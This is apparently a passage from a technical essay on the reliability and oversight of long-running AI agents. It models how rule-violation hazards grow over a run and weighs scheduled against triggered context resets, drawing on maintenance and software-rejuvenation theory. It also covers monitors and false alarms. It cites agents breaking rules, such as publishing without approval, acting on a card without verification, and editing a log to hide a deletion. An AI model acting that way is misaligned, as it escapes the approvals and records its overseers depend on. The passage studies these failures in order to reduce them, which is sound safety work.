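For a 99% target, the quantity in brackets is about 1/69. With a constant hazard, *k* is 1 and the 99% budget is therefore 1/69 of the median, which Ord rounds to 1/70. Other values of *k* give very different budgets, even for agents with the same 10-hour median:

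| Shape of the hazard | 80% budget | 95% budget | 99% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, *k* = 2 | 5.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 72 minutes |
| Constant, *k* = 1 | 3.2 hours | 44 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Falling, *k* = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 8 minutes | 31 seconds |

The value 0.6 is roughly what Hamilton found for agents in METR's data. A falling hazard gives the shortest budget because, with the median fixed, a hazard that falls later must start higher, so more failures happen early. The agent with the falling hazard succeeds more often than the other two only in runs longer than the median.

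Some tasks have an even longer safe period than *k* = 2 implies. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models with 200,000 prompts on repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or applying a long chain of simple formulas. Accuracy stayed close to 100% on short tasks and then dropped, so a constant error rate per output symbol fitted the results poorly. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors in the model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the context, build up as the context grows, and that the output becomes wrong only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

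Their formula depends on a noise rate ν and on the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. With two directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(νc²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The length at which the model is 99% accurate is then about 39% of the length at which it is 50% accurate. Applied to a 10-hour median, this would give a budget of nearly four hours. But these were tasks with a single right answer and no tools, and the formula failed completely in one case. It also describes separate tasks of different lengths, so it says little directly about the hazard within one run.

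### Why a median horizon says little about a safe budget

An agent with a 10-hour median could thus have a 99% budget of half a minute or several hours. METR's data narrow this range only a little. According to METR's retitled time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but the dataset is too limited to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%.

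Under the Weibull curve, a ratio of four implies a *k* of about 0.82, and a ratio of six implies about 0.63. With a 10-hour median, the 99% budget would be 3.4 minutes in the first case and 45 seconds in the second. Zhao gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9, which widens the budget to between 31 seconds and 5.4 minutes. METR's own log-logistic curve, with the exponent of 0.87 from its later work, gives about 3 minutes. All these figures extrapolate well beyond the data used to fit the curves. For humans, with a *k* of 0.37 and the same median, the method gives a 99% budget of 0.4 seconds, which is too short for any real task.

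Estimates for a single model are even noisier. Ord notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower *k* would explain the difference, but the fitted *k* was close to that of other agents. Ord was puzzled and suggests there may be too little data on any one model.

A mixture of tasks causes a separate problem, which more data of the same kind wouldn't solve. In the earlier example, half the tasks carry a 0.5% hazard at every step and the other half carry 5%. Across all tasks, the agent survives 35 steps about half the time. The 95% budget for a randomly chosen task is only 1 step, because the hard tasks cause many early failures. If the operator knows that a task is easy, the budget is 10 steps. The pooled curve doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones, so sorting tasks by risk beforehand, where possible, helps an operator more than fitting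 a better curve to all of them.

Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests a *k* of about 1.6 for a particular task. If the agent's median on that task were 10 hours, its 99% budget would be about 43 minutes. With the same median, the pooled *k* of 0.6 gives 31 seconds, but that *k* describes a task drawn at random from METR's set. METR measures task completion, so neither figure is a budget for rule-breaking. An operator would also have to convert human time into agent steps.

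Alternatively, an operator can count violations directly in runs of the intended kind and length. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs contain a violation, the operator needs about 300 runs without one, or 150,000 steps if each run has 500. This method requires no assumption about how the risk changes during a run, but the result applies only to tasks like those tested.

### Limiting irreversible harm

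Counting violations gives the agent no credit for repairing damage. Suppose an agent copies a confidential file to a public folder. This breaks a rule, but the harm may be small if the agent deletes the copy before anyone opens it. An operator may therefore want to limit the chance that a run causes irreversible damage.

Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run returns to the clean state with probability *r*, fails permanently with probability *b*, or stays contaminated. With their illustrative values of *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, an agent that never recovers (*r* = 0) has about a 0.1 chance of completing 100 steps without failing. Raising *r* to 0.25 increases that chance to about 0.6.

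The effect is large because a contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails first is b/(b + r). This is 1 without recovery and one in six with *r* = 0.25. Over a long run, the hazard of permanent failure is roughly

q × b/(b + r)

or 0.5% per step with recovery, compared with 3% without it. An operator can therefore reduce this risk either by preventing errors or by detecting and correcting them sooner.

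Recovery helps much less when the target is strict. The same model gives these budgets:

| Required chance of not having failed | No recovery | *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43 steps | 153 steps |
| 95% | 9 steps | 14 steps |
| 99% | 4 steps | 4 steps |

Without recovery, a contaminated run lasts 20 steps on average before it fails, so recovery usually makes no difference to whether a short run fails. The output may still be damaged, though. After 9 steps without recovery, fewer than 5% of runs have failed, but almost 20% are contaminated. If someone will use the output without checking it, the chance that the run ends clean is the better measure. Over 100 steps, this chance rises from about 0.05 to 0.6 when *r* rises from 0 to 0.25.

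It is unclear whether agents recover as often as this. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, no response fully removed an error, but a sample of failures leaves out the runs in which recovery worked. They also cite results for GPT-4 in SWE-agent, an early coding agent. The agent's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that difference may be because the edits that failed were harder. If errors make recovery less likely, a constant *r* is too optimistic for a run that has been contaminated for many steps.

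### A million steps without an error

On some tasks, extra computation can make each step far more reliable than the model's ordinary answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system, MAKER, correctly made all 1,048,575 moves in the shortest solution for 20 disks.

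Even a 50% chance of completing that many moves requires an error rate below 7 in 10 million. MAKER's underlying model, gpt-4.1-mini, made about one error per 1,000 moves in its shorter responses. MAKER reduced the error rate to the required level by combining small separate contexts with voting.

For each move, MAKER made new calls to the model. Each prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which became the input for the next step. No call contained the full history, so old mistakes could not accumulate in the context. When Meyerson and colleagues tested larger puzzles, the error rate per move stayed nearly the same.

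At each step, MAKER sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. Suppose that the model gives the correct answer with probability *p*, and that all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The vote then selects the correct answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With a 1% error rate per sample and a required lead of two votes, the error rate after voting is about 1 in 10,000. Over 100 steps, the chance of any error falls from 63% to about 1%, at roughly twice the number of calls. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To complete *s* steps with probability *T*, it is

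k = ln(T^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up. With one error in 1,000 samples, a lead of three is enough for the million-move puzzle at a 95% target. This was the lead that Meyerson and colleagues used.

The formula assumes that errors in different samples are independent. MAKER discarded answers that were in the wrong format or reached a limit of 750 tokens. Long answers often signaled confusion, and their error rate was around 10%. Discarding badly formatted answers also reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Some correlation remained, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

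Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the correct strategy, so the model only had to apply it. A short description of the disks contains everything needed to choose the next move. Each move has one correct answer that a program can compare exactly, and MAKER can finish the vote before the move is made. The method also needs the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks can be split up this way.

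A much shorter puzzle shows what happens when the last condition fails. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested one-step contexts on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces per side, the puzzle takes 168 moves, and the model o4-mini succeeded in 16% of runs with voting and in none without it. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but in puzzles of this size or larger it got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct and there is only one alternative, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the correct answer to 23%, and requiring a larger lead reduces it further.

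One-step contexts also prevent the model from correcting earlier errors, because once the vote has accepted a wrong position, each later call treats it as correct. Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. The model could then detect that a move led to a contradiction and revise it. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces per side, which take 195 moves. The result suggests that a context can be too small as well as too large, because some of the discarded history would have helped the model correct itself.

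Voting on each action before the agent takes it could lower the hazard of rule violations in the same way, if the model commits them only occasionally. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the stolen bank card without verification in all three repetitions, so a vote among them would not have prevented the violation. Shen and colleagues instead add a program that checks each proposed action against the stored rules and either blocks it or first carries out the missing safety step, such as asking for approval. With this check and automatic reminders of the rules, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in five repetitions of their 103 scenarios. The check doesn't depend on which answer the model prefers, but it covers only rules that the system has extracted correctly and matched to the task.

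## Why is a reset after a violation worth more when hazard escalates?

Voting and rule checks can stop a violation before it happens, but a reset afterward can't undo it and can only help in the steps that remain. Suppose an agent has just broken a rule, the operator notices at once, and *m* steps are left. The operator can let the agent carry on or clear its context. Assume for now that the reset always works, takes no extra steps, and is the only way back to the clean state.

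### The value of one reset

Under constant hazard, each step has the same probability q₀ of a violation, so the operator should expect *m*q₀ more violations over the *m* remaining steps, with or without a reset. With 50 steps left in the running example, that is 0.5 violations. In practice, a reset makes things slightly worse. If the fresh agent needs *c* extra steps to reread files and find its place, those steps take time and add *c*q₀ expected violations.

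Under escalating hazard, the violation has raised the probability at every remaining step to q₁, so continuing carries *m*q₁ expected violations. A reset returns the agent to the clean state. From there it behaves like a new run of *m* steps, which has E(m) expected violations. The gain from resetting is therefore

G(m) = mq₁ − E(m)

Substituting the earlier formula for E(m) cancels the *m*q₁ terms and leaves

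G(m) = (q₁ − q₀) × (1 − (1 − q₀)ᵐ)/q₀

The second factor is the expected number of steps the agent spends in the clean state after the reset. The agent is certainly clean at the first step after the reset, clean at the second with probability 1 − q₀, at the third with probability (1 − q₀)², and so on. These probabilities add up to the fraction above. At each clean step, the reset has lowered the hazard from q₁ to q₀. Once the agent breaks a rule again, its hazard is the same as if nobody had reset it.

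With 50 steps left in the running example, the agent can expect 39.5 clean steps after a reset. The hazard at each of those steps is 0.19 lower than it would have been without the reset, so resetting reduces the expected number of violations by 7.5, from 10 to 2.5. With 10 steps left, resetting reduces it from 2.0 to 0.18.

| Steps left | Continue | Reset once | Reset now and after every later violation |
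|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 18.0 | 6.7 | 0.90 |

One reset is nearly as good as repeated resets when few steps remain, because the agent probably won't break another rule. With 90 steps left, the agent will probably break a rule again, so the operator needs the option of a second reset.

Over the 100-step run, the agent averages 7.95 violations with no reset, 2.9 with at most one reset, 1.4 with at most two, and 1.0 with an immediate reset after every violation. The last figure equals the constant-hazard count because the agent then takes every step in the clean state. None of these policies changes the 63% chance of at least one violation, since they take effect only after the first one.

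The gain from a reset can outweigh the added risk of repeating a good deal of work. With 50 steps left, even restarting the entire 100-step task has fewer expected violations (7.95) than finishing the current run (10). The same is true whenever at least 40 steps remain. Restarting also takes extra time and discards the work, so an ordinary reset is better if it clears the escalated state equally well.

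### Agents with the same average rate

An average of 7.95 violations in 100 steps is about 0.08 per step. A second agent with a constant hazard of 0.08 would have about the same average rate. With 50 steps left after a violation, this second agent can expect about 4 more violations whether or not the operator resets it. An operator therefore can't tell from the average rate alone whether resets help.

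The share of runs without violations is more informative. In the running example, 37% of runs have no violations, compared with about 1 in 4,000 for the agent with the constant hazard of 0.08. Many violation-free runs alongside a few very bad ones mean that violations cluster. Resets can be worth much only if violations cluster, but a mixture of safe and risky tasks also produces clustering, and in that case a reset doesn't help.

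### What makes the gain smaller

The gain from a reset depends first on the gap between q₀ and q₁. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with thinking enabled and found that wrong answers in the history did not affect later accuracy. They also found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning. If rule-breaking worked the same way in such a model, q₁ would equal q₀ and a reset would gain nothing. A reset could even do harm, because an agent that has received an error message or a reprimand might be more careful afterwards, and the reset would erase that lesson.

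An agent may also return to the clean state by itself. Suppose that it does so with probability *r* after each escalated step. The gain becomes

G(m) = (q₁ − q₀) × (1 − (1 − q₀ − r)ᵐ)/(q₀ + r)

Without recovery, the gain from a reset keeps growing for a long time as *m* increases, but with recovery it levels off at (q₁ − q₀)/(q₀ + r), because the agent would soon have returned to the lower hazard anyway. At *r* = 0.25, a reset in the running example prevents at most 0.73 violations on average, however long the run.

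The gain from a reset may be small when the influence of an error fades quickly, as Lee's tool-call data suggest. If an off-path call raises the risk only at the next call, by 22.7 percentage points, it causes 0.227 + 0.227² + 0.227³ + … further off-path calls, or about 0.29 in total. Even a perfect reset after every off-path call would prevent only one more for every three or four resets. In runs that eventually failed, the effect on the next call was 24.7 points, which raises the total only to 0.33. Off-path calls are mostly harmless detours, and violations may have a more lasting influence. But expecting a reset to prevent seven violations means assuming that the escalated state persists for dozens of steps. One of Lee's failed runs made 32 more off-path calls after leaving the path, but this is a single example, and the agent may have been stuck on one bad approach.

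A reset can fail because of carry-over, for instance when a handoff note repeats the agent's excuse for breaking the rule. If the chance of failure is ρ, the gain from a single reset falls from G(m) to (1 − ρ)G(m).

| Violations prevented by one reset | 10 steps left | 50 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery, reset always works | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| No recovery, half of resets fail | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 10% chance of recovery per step, reset always works | 1.2 | 1.7 |
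| 25% chance of recovery per step, reset always works | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the operator resets after every violation, carry-over does less damage than the single-reset figures suggest, because the operator can try again at the next violation if a reset fails. With ρ = 0.5, the 100-step run averages 1.8 violations, compared with 1.0 with perfect resets and 7.95 with no resets. This assumes that each reset succeeds or fails independently. If the same contaminated file causes every reset to fail in half of the runs and none to fail in the other half, the average is 4.5.

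### When later violations are also worse

Counting violations treats them all as equal. An agent that has broken one rule may go on to break more serious ones, for example by editing a log to hide an earlier deletion. Let a violation cost s₀ in the clean state and s₁ in the escalated state. The gain, measured in harm, is

(q₁s₁ − q₀s₀) × (1 − (1 − q₀)ᵐ)/q₀

If escalated violations are three times as harmful as clean ones, continuing for 50 steps in the running example leads to 30 units of harm, and resetting leads to 6.7. A reset prevents 23 units, about three times as many as when all violations are equally harmful.

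A reset can be worthwhile even if violations don't become more frequent, because it can make later ones less harmful. With q₀ and q₁ both at 1% and the same threefold difference in harm, a reset with 50 steps left prevents about 0.8 of the 1.5 units of expected harm. The formula assumes that the context makes later violations worse. If they are worse because the agent has obtained an administrator password, clearing the context doesn't take the password away.

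### Replacing machines before they fail

Engineers have long asked when it is worth renewing a system that still works. In *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, Barlow and Hunter (1960) used renewal theory to find the maintenance schedule that keeps a system running for the largest share of the time. They compared a policy that renews the system after a set time without a failure, or at the failure if that comes first, with one that renews it after a set amount of operation, however many failures have occurred. Under the second policy, failures between renewals get quick repairs that leave the failure rate as it was just before the failure.

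The first kind, known as age replacement, has a simple cost formula. Let a planned replacement at age *T* cost c₁ and a replacement after a failure cost c₂. If *F* is the probability of a failure before age *T*, the long-run cost per hour is

(c₂F + c₁(1 − F)) / (average hours until replacement)

With a constant failure rate λ, this simplifies to

λc₂ + λc₁/(e^(λT) − 1)

The first term is the cost of failures, which does not depend on *T*. The second is the cost of planned replacements, which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Under constant hazard, the best policy is therefore never to replace a working part, for the same reason that resets gain nothing.

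According to Fox (1965), *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*, planned replacement makes sense only if a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the failure rate is strictly increasing. A later letter, *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proves that the best replacement age never falls where the failure rate is decreasing. If an agent's hazard is highest at the start of a run and falls as its context grows, a reset would return it to the most dangerous period.

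Ageing in these models depends on elapsed time, whereas an event causes escalation. *Optimal Preventive Maintenance Policies for Repairable Systems* is closer to escalation because the system's failure rate increases with the number of repairs, even though each repair improves the system. Carry-over also has a precedent in Nakagawa (1981), *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, which includes a model in which maintenance leaves the failure rate unchanged with a certain probability. In two other models, maintenance makes the unit somewhat younger but not new, which resembles a compaction that removes part of an agent's history.

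### Restarting software that has degraded

In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues applied the idea to programs at AT&T, including a system that collected telephone billing data. Rejuvenation means stopping a program gracefully and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. A program that runs for weeks can accumulate problems, such as memory it never releases, and a restart clears them even if nobody has found the underlying bug.

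Their model has a robust state, a degraded state in which failure is possible, and a failed state. Repair after a failure and rejuvenation both return the program to the robust state. Suppose the program stays robust for 240 hours on average and then lasts another 72 hours before failing. Repair takes 2 hours and rejuvenation takes 15 minutes. Without rejuvenation, the program is down for 2 of every 314 hours, or 0.64% of the time. If the operator rejuvenates it as soon as it degrades, it is down for 0.10% of the time. Rejuvenation therefore lowers the total cost of downtime unless an hour of planned downtime costs more than about 6.1 times as much as an hour of failure. Wang and Machida (2024), in *A CTMDP Modeling for Multi-Stage Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, give a general formula for this ratio, but their stated condition swaps the two costs and, read literally, would favour rejuvenating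 a program that never fails.

The escalated agent corresponds to the degraded program. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi find in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* that if the failure rate is constant within the degraded state, the operator should rejuvenate the program as soon as it enters that state or not at all. The same applies to resetting an agent if the escalated hazard stays at q₁. If the reset is worthwhile, waiting only adds steps at the higher hazard. If the failure rate keeps rising within the degraded state, it can be best to wait before rejuvenating.

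Wang and Machida extend the model to a program that degrades in stages, each with a higher failure rate. The best policy may be to rejuvenate at the first stage, to wait for the second, or never to rejuvenate. The faster rejuvenation is relative to repair, the earlier it is worth doing. A staged model may suit agents better than one in which the failure rate jumps once, because accuracy in the bookkeeping experiment by Sinha and colleagues fell steadily as the share of errors in the history grew. An operator whose resets are disruptive might therefore reasonably tolerate one minor violation and reset after the second.

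Dohi and colleagues also doubt that repairing a failure renews a program, and they analyse a version of their model in which rejuvenation follows every repair. An agent that restores a file it wrongly deleted has repaired the damage, but its context still contains the deletion. If this record of the violation raises the hazard, the operator should reset the agent even after a successful repair.

### Restarting a search that is taking too long

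Computer scientists reached a similar result for randomised algorithms, whose running time depends on luck. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied programs that always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable time to find it. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart after a fixed cutoff, chosen to minimise

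(average time spent per attempt) / (probability that an attempt finishes)

Suppose a search takes one minute half the time and 1,000 minutes otherwise. Without restarts, it takes about 500 minutes on average. If we restart it whenever it hasn't finished after one minute, it needs two attempts on average and so takes two minutes. But if the search has the same chance of finishing in every minute, restarting doesn't change the average time, whatever the cutoff.

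A restart helps here because a search that has already run for more than a minute has worse prospects than a new one. Likewise, replacing a machine, rejuvenating a program or resetting an agent is worthwhile only if the fresh one's prospects are better by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of the change.

Restarting also helps only if results vary between attempts, because an agent that fails a task every time gains nothing from another try. In Lee's data, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 57.4% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but failed at least one run on nearly half of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 7.6% of the tasks at least once and none in all three runs. Restarts could therefore help with a larger share of the tasks Gemini could solve, but it could solve far fewer.

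### Which assumptions hold for agents

The comparison between old and fresh applies to agents as it does to machine parts. It is less safe to assume that renewal is complete, because a reset agent inherits the old agent's files and perhaps a note from it, while a new part keeps nothing from the old one.

Most of the maintenance results also minimise a long-run average for systems that run forever. An agent's run ends, so the value of a reset depends on how many steps are left, and a violation at step 99 of 100 hardly justifies a reset. Garg, Huang and colleagues study a closer case, a program that has to finish a job, in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*.

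A program can enter the degraded state without doing any harm, and rejuvenation may then prevent the first failure. In the escalating-hazard model, however, the agent enters the escalated state by committing a violation, so a reset triggered by that violation comes too late to prevent it. If the first violation is the one that matters, such as publishing a password, rejuvenation theory is of little help. Dohi and colleagues also assume that the operator can observe when the program degrades. An agent's operator may not notice a violation for many steps, and each step of delay reduces the benefit of a reset.

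### A task that provokes violations

The calculation assumes that the first violation caused the higher hazard, but the task itself may have caused both. Suppose an agent must publish a software update by noon and needs approval to publish, but nobody is available to approve it. The agent publishes anyway. A fresh agent that takes over the next update has the same instructions and deadline, and finds the same people unavailable, so its hazard may be 20% from the first step.

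This has a parallel in software. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* places ageing within a classification of faults as deterministic or transient. A deterministic fault causes the same failure whenever the program receives the same input, even after a restart. A transient fault tends to disappear on a retry. Dohi and colleagues say common experience suggests that most software failures are transient. Nobody has shown that most rule violations by agents are transient, and some do recur. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the stolen bank card without verification each time it continued from the same point.

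The objection also undermines the test for clustering. Suppose 37% of tasks never cause a violation and the other 63% carry a constant hazard of 12.5% per step. Over 100 steps, this mix of tasks would produce almost the same average number of violations and share of clean runs as the running example, but resets would prevent none of the violations.

The timing of the first violation would differ, however. In runs with a violation, the first one comes at about step 8 on average in this mixture and at about step 42 under escalating hazard. An early violation is therefore more likely than a late one to come from a task that provokes violations. Suppose one task in twenty carries a 20% hazard at every step, whatever the agent has done, and the rest behave as in the running example. The chance that the agent is on a provoking task is 51% if the first violation comes at step 1, 13% if it comes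 at step 10, and 0.2% if it comes at step 30.

A reset gains nothing on a provoking task, so its expected gain falls by the same percentage. After a violation at step 1, its expected gain is about half of G(m). The timing of a violation is less useful if the provocation comes late, for instance when the agent first needs approval at step 60.

The agent's behavior after the reset is also evidence about the task. If the first violation came at step 10 and the fresh agent breaks a rule within five steps, the chance that the task itself provokes violations rises from 13% to 68%. A reset that failed to clear the escalated state would produce much the same pattern. In either case, repeating the same reset is unlikely to help, and the operator would do better to change the task, supply the missing approval or stop the run.

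A provoking task makes a reset less valuable even when the agent's history also influences its behavior. Suppose the task gives even a fresh agent a 10% hazard, and a violation raises it to 20%. With 50 steps left, a reset then prevents only 1.0 violations instead of 7.5, because the drop in hazard is about half as large and the benefit ends when the agent breaks another rule, after about 10 steps on average.

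The bookkeeping experiment showed that history alone can cause errors in models without thinking, but it remains open whether history alone also causes violations in realistic work. An experiment proposed by Lee could be adapted to test this. The experimenter copies a run and its environment at the point where the agent has drifted, lets one copy continue, and gives the other either a fresh start along the usual sequence of tools or a prompt that nudges it towards them. To study violations, the experimenter would have to copy the run just after the first violation and clear the context without adding advice, since the advice could itself produce an improvement. If both copies then broke rules equally often, the cause would be the task or something in the files that the reset had left behind. If the reset copy broke fewer rules, the difference would directly measure G(m).

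## Should resets follow a schedule or a warning sign?

So far, we have assumed that the operator notices every violation immediately. An operator who can't do that could instead reset the agent at fixed intervals. This needs no detector, but most resets would interrupt an agent that has committed no violation since the last reset, and a violation just after a reset would keep influencing the agent until the next reset. Waiting for a warning sign avoids both problems if the sign appears soon after a violation and rarely at other times.

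### Resets at fixed intervals

If the operator resets the agent every *L* steps, each interval behaves like a short run of its own, with E(L) expected violations. In the running example, this gives:

| Policy over 100 steps | Expected violations | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | 8.0 | 0 |
| Every 50 steps | 5.0 | 1 |
| Every 25 steps | 3.1 | 3 |
| Every 10 steps | 1.8 | 9 |
| Immediately after each violation | 1.0 | about 1 |

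Shorter intervals between scheduled resets help because the agent spends less time in the escalated state. But a schedule would need a reset after every step to match perfect detection, which needs about one reset per run. Neither scheduled nor triggered resets change the 63% chance of at least one violation.

To find the best interval, we need a price for resets. Let *C* be the cost of one reset, measured in violations. An operator who would accept one extra violation to avoid two resets has *C* = 0.5. Over a long run with one reset per interval, the cost per step is (E(L) + C)/L. With the earlier approximation for E(L), this is

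q₀ + q₀(q₁ − q₀)(L − 1)/2 + C/L

The middle term is the cost of escalation, which grows with the interval, and the last term is the cost of resets, which shrinks. The total is lowest where a slightly longer interval would add as much to one as it saves on the other, or q₀(q₁ − q₀)/2 = C/L². The best interval is therefore

L = √(2C / (q₀(q₁ − q₀)))

In the running example with *C* = 0.5, this is 23 steps. The exact formula for E(L) gives 25, at a cost of 5.1 per 100 steps. The choice isn't delicate, since an interval twice as long costs 6.0. Because of the square root, a reset that costs four times as much should happen half as often. (The best interval for saving work depends on other quantities, because a save leaves the context as it is.)

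The formula also shows how much depends on escalation. As q₁ approaches q₀, the interval grows without limit:

| Escalated hazard q₁ | Best interval, square-root formula | Best interval, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 steps | 25 steps |
| 5% | 50 steps | 61 steps |
| 2% | 100 steps | 167 steps |
| 1.5% or less | 141 steps or more | never reset |

The last row differs because the approximation fails for long intervals. One reset can prevent at most (q₁ − q₀)/q₀ violations, however many steps remain. This limit is 19 in the running example but only 0.5 when q₁ is 1.5%, so a reset that does as much harm as 0.5 violations can never give a net benefit there.

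Some people already reset agents on a schedule. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that worked by itself for tens of hours. Even with compaction, it became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Resetting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a message to update its memory files, which the next session could read. The resets were meant to keep the agent busy, so the hourly interval is weak evidence about how often to reset an agent that might break rules.

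### When the hazard depends on length

A schedule can also help if the hazard rises with elapsed length and violations have no effect on it. Under the Weibull curve, the *cumulative hazard* over a run of length *T* is (T/λ)ᵏ. The chance of a clean run is e raised to minus this number. If the operator cuts the run into *m* equal segments, and each reset returns the hazard to its starting value, the total becomes

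m × (T/(mλ))ᵏ = m^(1−k) × (T/λ)ᵏ

Splitting the run into *m* segments therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by m^(1−k). With four segments, the hazard falls to a quarter at *k* = 2, stays the same at *k* = 1, and rises by 74% at *k* = 0.6. If the unbroken run has a 63% chance of a violation, the split run has a 22% chance at *k* = 2 and an 82% chance at *k* = 0.6. A schedule reduces the chance of at least one violation under rising hazard, which it can't do under escalating hazard.

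When resets have a cost and *k* is above 1, the best interval is

L = λ(C/(k − 1))^(1/k)

For *k* = 2, λ = 100 steps and *C* = 0.5, this gives an interval of 71 steps. The interval grows without limit as *k* falls towards 1, and when *k* is 1 or less, the operator should never reset on a schedule.

The estimates of *k* from METR's data lead to opposite advice. With Hamilton's pooled value of 0.6, splitting a run into four segments would be much worse than leaving it whole, whereas with the value of about 1.6 that Zhao's model gives for a single task, it would cut the cumulative hazard to 44% of the unsplit run's. The pooled value is the weaker guide because it may come from mixing easy and hard tasks whose hazards are constant. In that case, a reset doesn't send the agent back to a more dangerous period, and splitting the run changes nothing. Both estimates also cover only task failure.

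Some evidence suggests that models become more likely to break rules as a run goes on. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave models things to do and things to avoid in ordinary, non-adversarial technical conversations. By turn 13 of a debugging session, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every response, but it used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. Two other models also used bullet points more often as the context grew, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule in 363 trials. The longer context may itself weaken the rule, or each bulleted answer may make the next more likely. A scheduled reset should help in either case, except with models like Gemma that rarely break the rules anyway.

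### Late, missed and false alarms

Now suppose that the operator learns of a violation *d* steps after it happens. The agent works for 1/q₀ steps on average until it breaks a rule, then for *d* more steps at the higher hazard before the reset. Each such cycle contains 1 + dq₁ violations on average, so the long-run rate per step is

q₀(1 + dq₁) / (1 + dq₀)

In the running example, a delay of 5 steps leads to two violations every 105 steps. This raises the rate from 1.0 to about 1.9 per 100 steps, slightly higher than with a reset every 10 steps. A delay of 20 steps raises it to 4.2. The triggered policy still resets far less often, so at *C* = 0.5 it does better overall than the best schedule as long as the delay is at most 24 steps.

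Missed violations have a similar effect. If the detector misses half of them at random, it usually gets another chance soon, because the next violation comes 5 steps later on average. The rate is again about 1.9. Missing the same kind of violation every time is much worse. A checker that looked only for the incident number would have given Mistral Large 3 a perfect score, even though most of its responses broke the other rule. If an agent breaks only rules that the detector doesn't cover, triggered resets never happen and the rate returns to 8.0. Adding a reset every 25 steps would limit it to 3.1, so a schedule is a useful backstop even when the operator has a detector.

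False alarms cause unnecessary resets. Suppose the detector catches every violation immediately but also raises an alarm at 5% of clean steps. Since only 1% of steps contain a violation, about five alarms in six are false. At *C* = 0.5, these false alarms add 2.5 units of loss per 100 steps, for a total of about 4.0. This is still less than the best schedule's 5.1, and the two policies do equally well at a false-alarm rate of about 7% per step.

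An operator who receives a doubtful alarm can compare what a reset would save with what it costs. If π is the probability that the agent really is in the escalated state, a reset pays when

π × G(m) > C

where G(m) is the number of violations that one perfect reset prevents with *m* steps left. With 50 steps left and *C* = 0.5, the operator should reset even if the alarm has only a 7% chance of being right. With 5 steps left, the chance must be at least 54%. If the agent recovers by itself with a 25% chance per step, it must be at least 68% however many steps remain. If q₁ equals q₀, no alarm justifies a reset, however accurate it is. Carry-over raises all these thresholds, because it multiplies the left side by 1 − ρ.

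### Why accuracy doesn't determine the value of an alarm

The same problem arises when the aim is to finish a task. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, studied monitors that predict failure and trigger a restart with the remaining budget. Let *u* be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and *v* the chance that a fresh one would succeed. If the monitor flags a share τ of the failing attempts and φ of the successful ones, restarting after each alarm changes the success rate by

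(1 − u)τv − uφ(1 − v)

The first term counts failures that the restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it destroys.

Suppose half of the attempts would succeed, and the monitor flags 90% of the failing ones and 10% of the others. It is then right 90% of the time, and the formula reduces to 0.5*v* − 0.05. If a fresh attempt never succeeds, resetting on the monitor's flags lowers the success rate by 5 points. At *v* = 10% it makes no difference, and at *v* = 80% it raises the success rate by 35 points. A list of a monitor's correct and false alarms therefore can't show whether acting on them would help, because that also depends on *v*. These figures are hypothetical, and Jain and Vedam did not build such a monitor.

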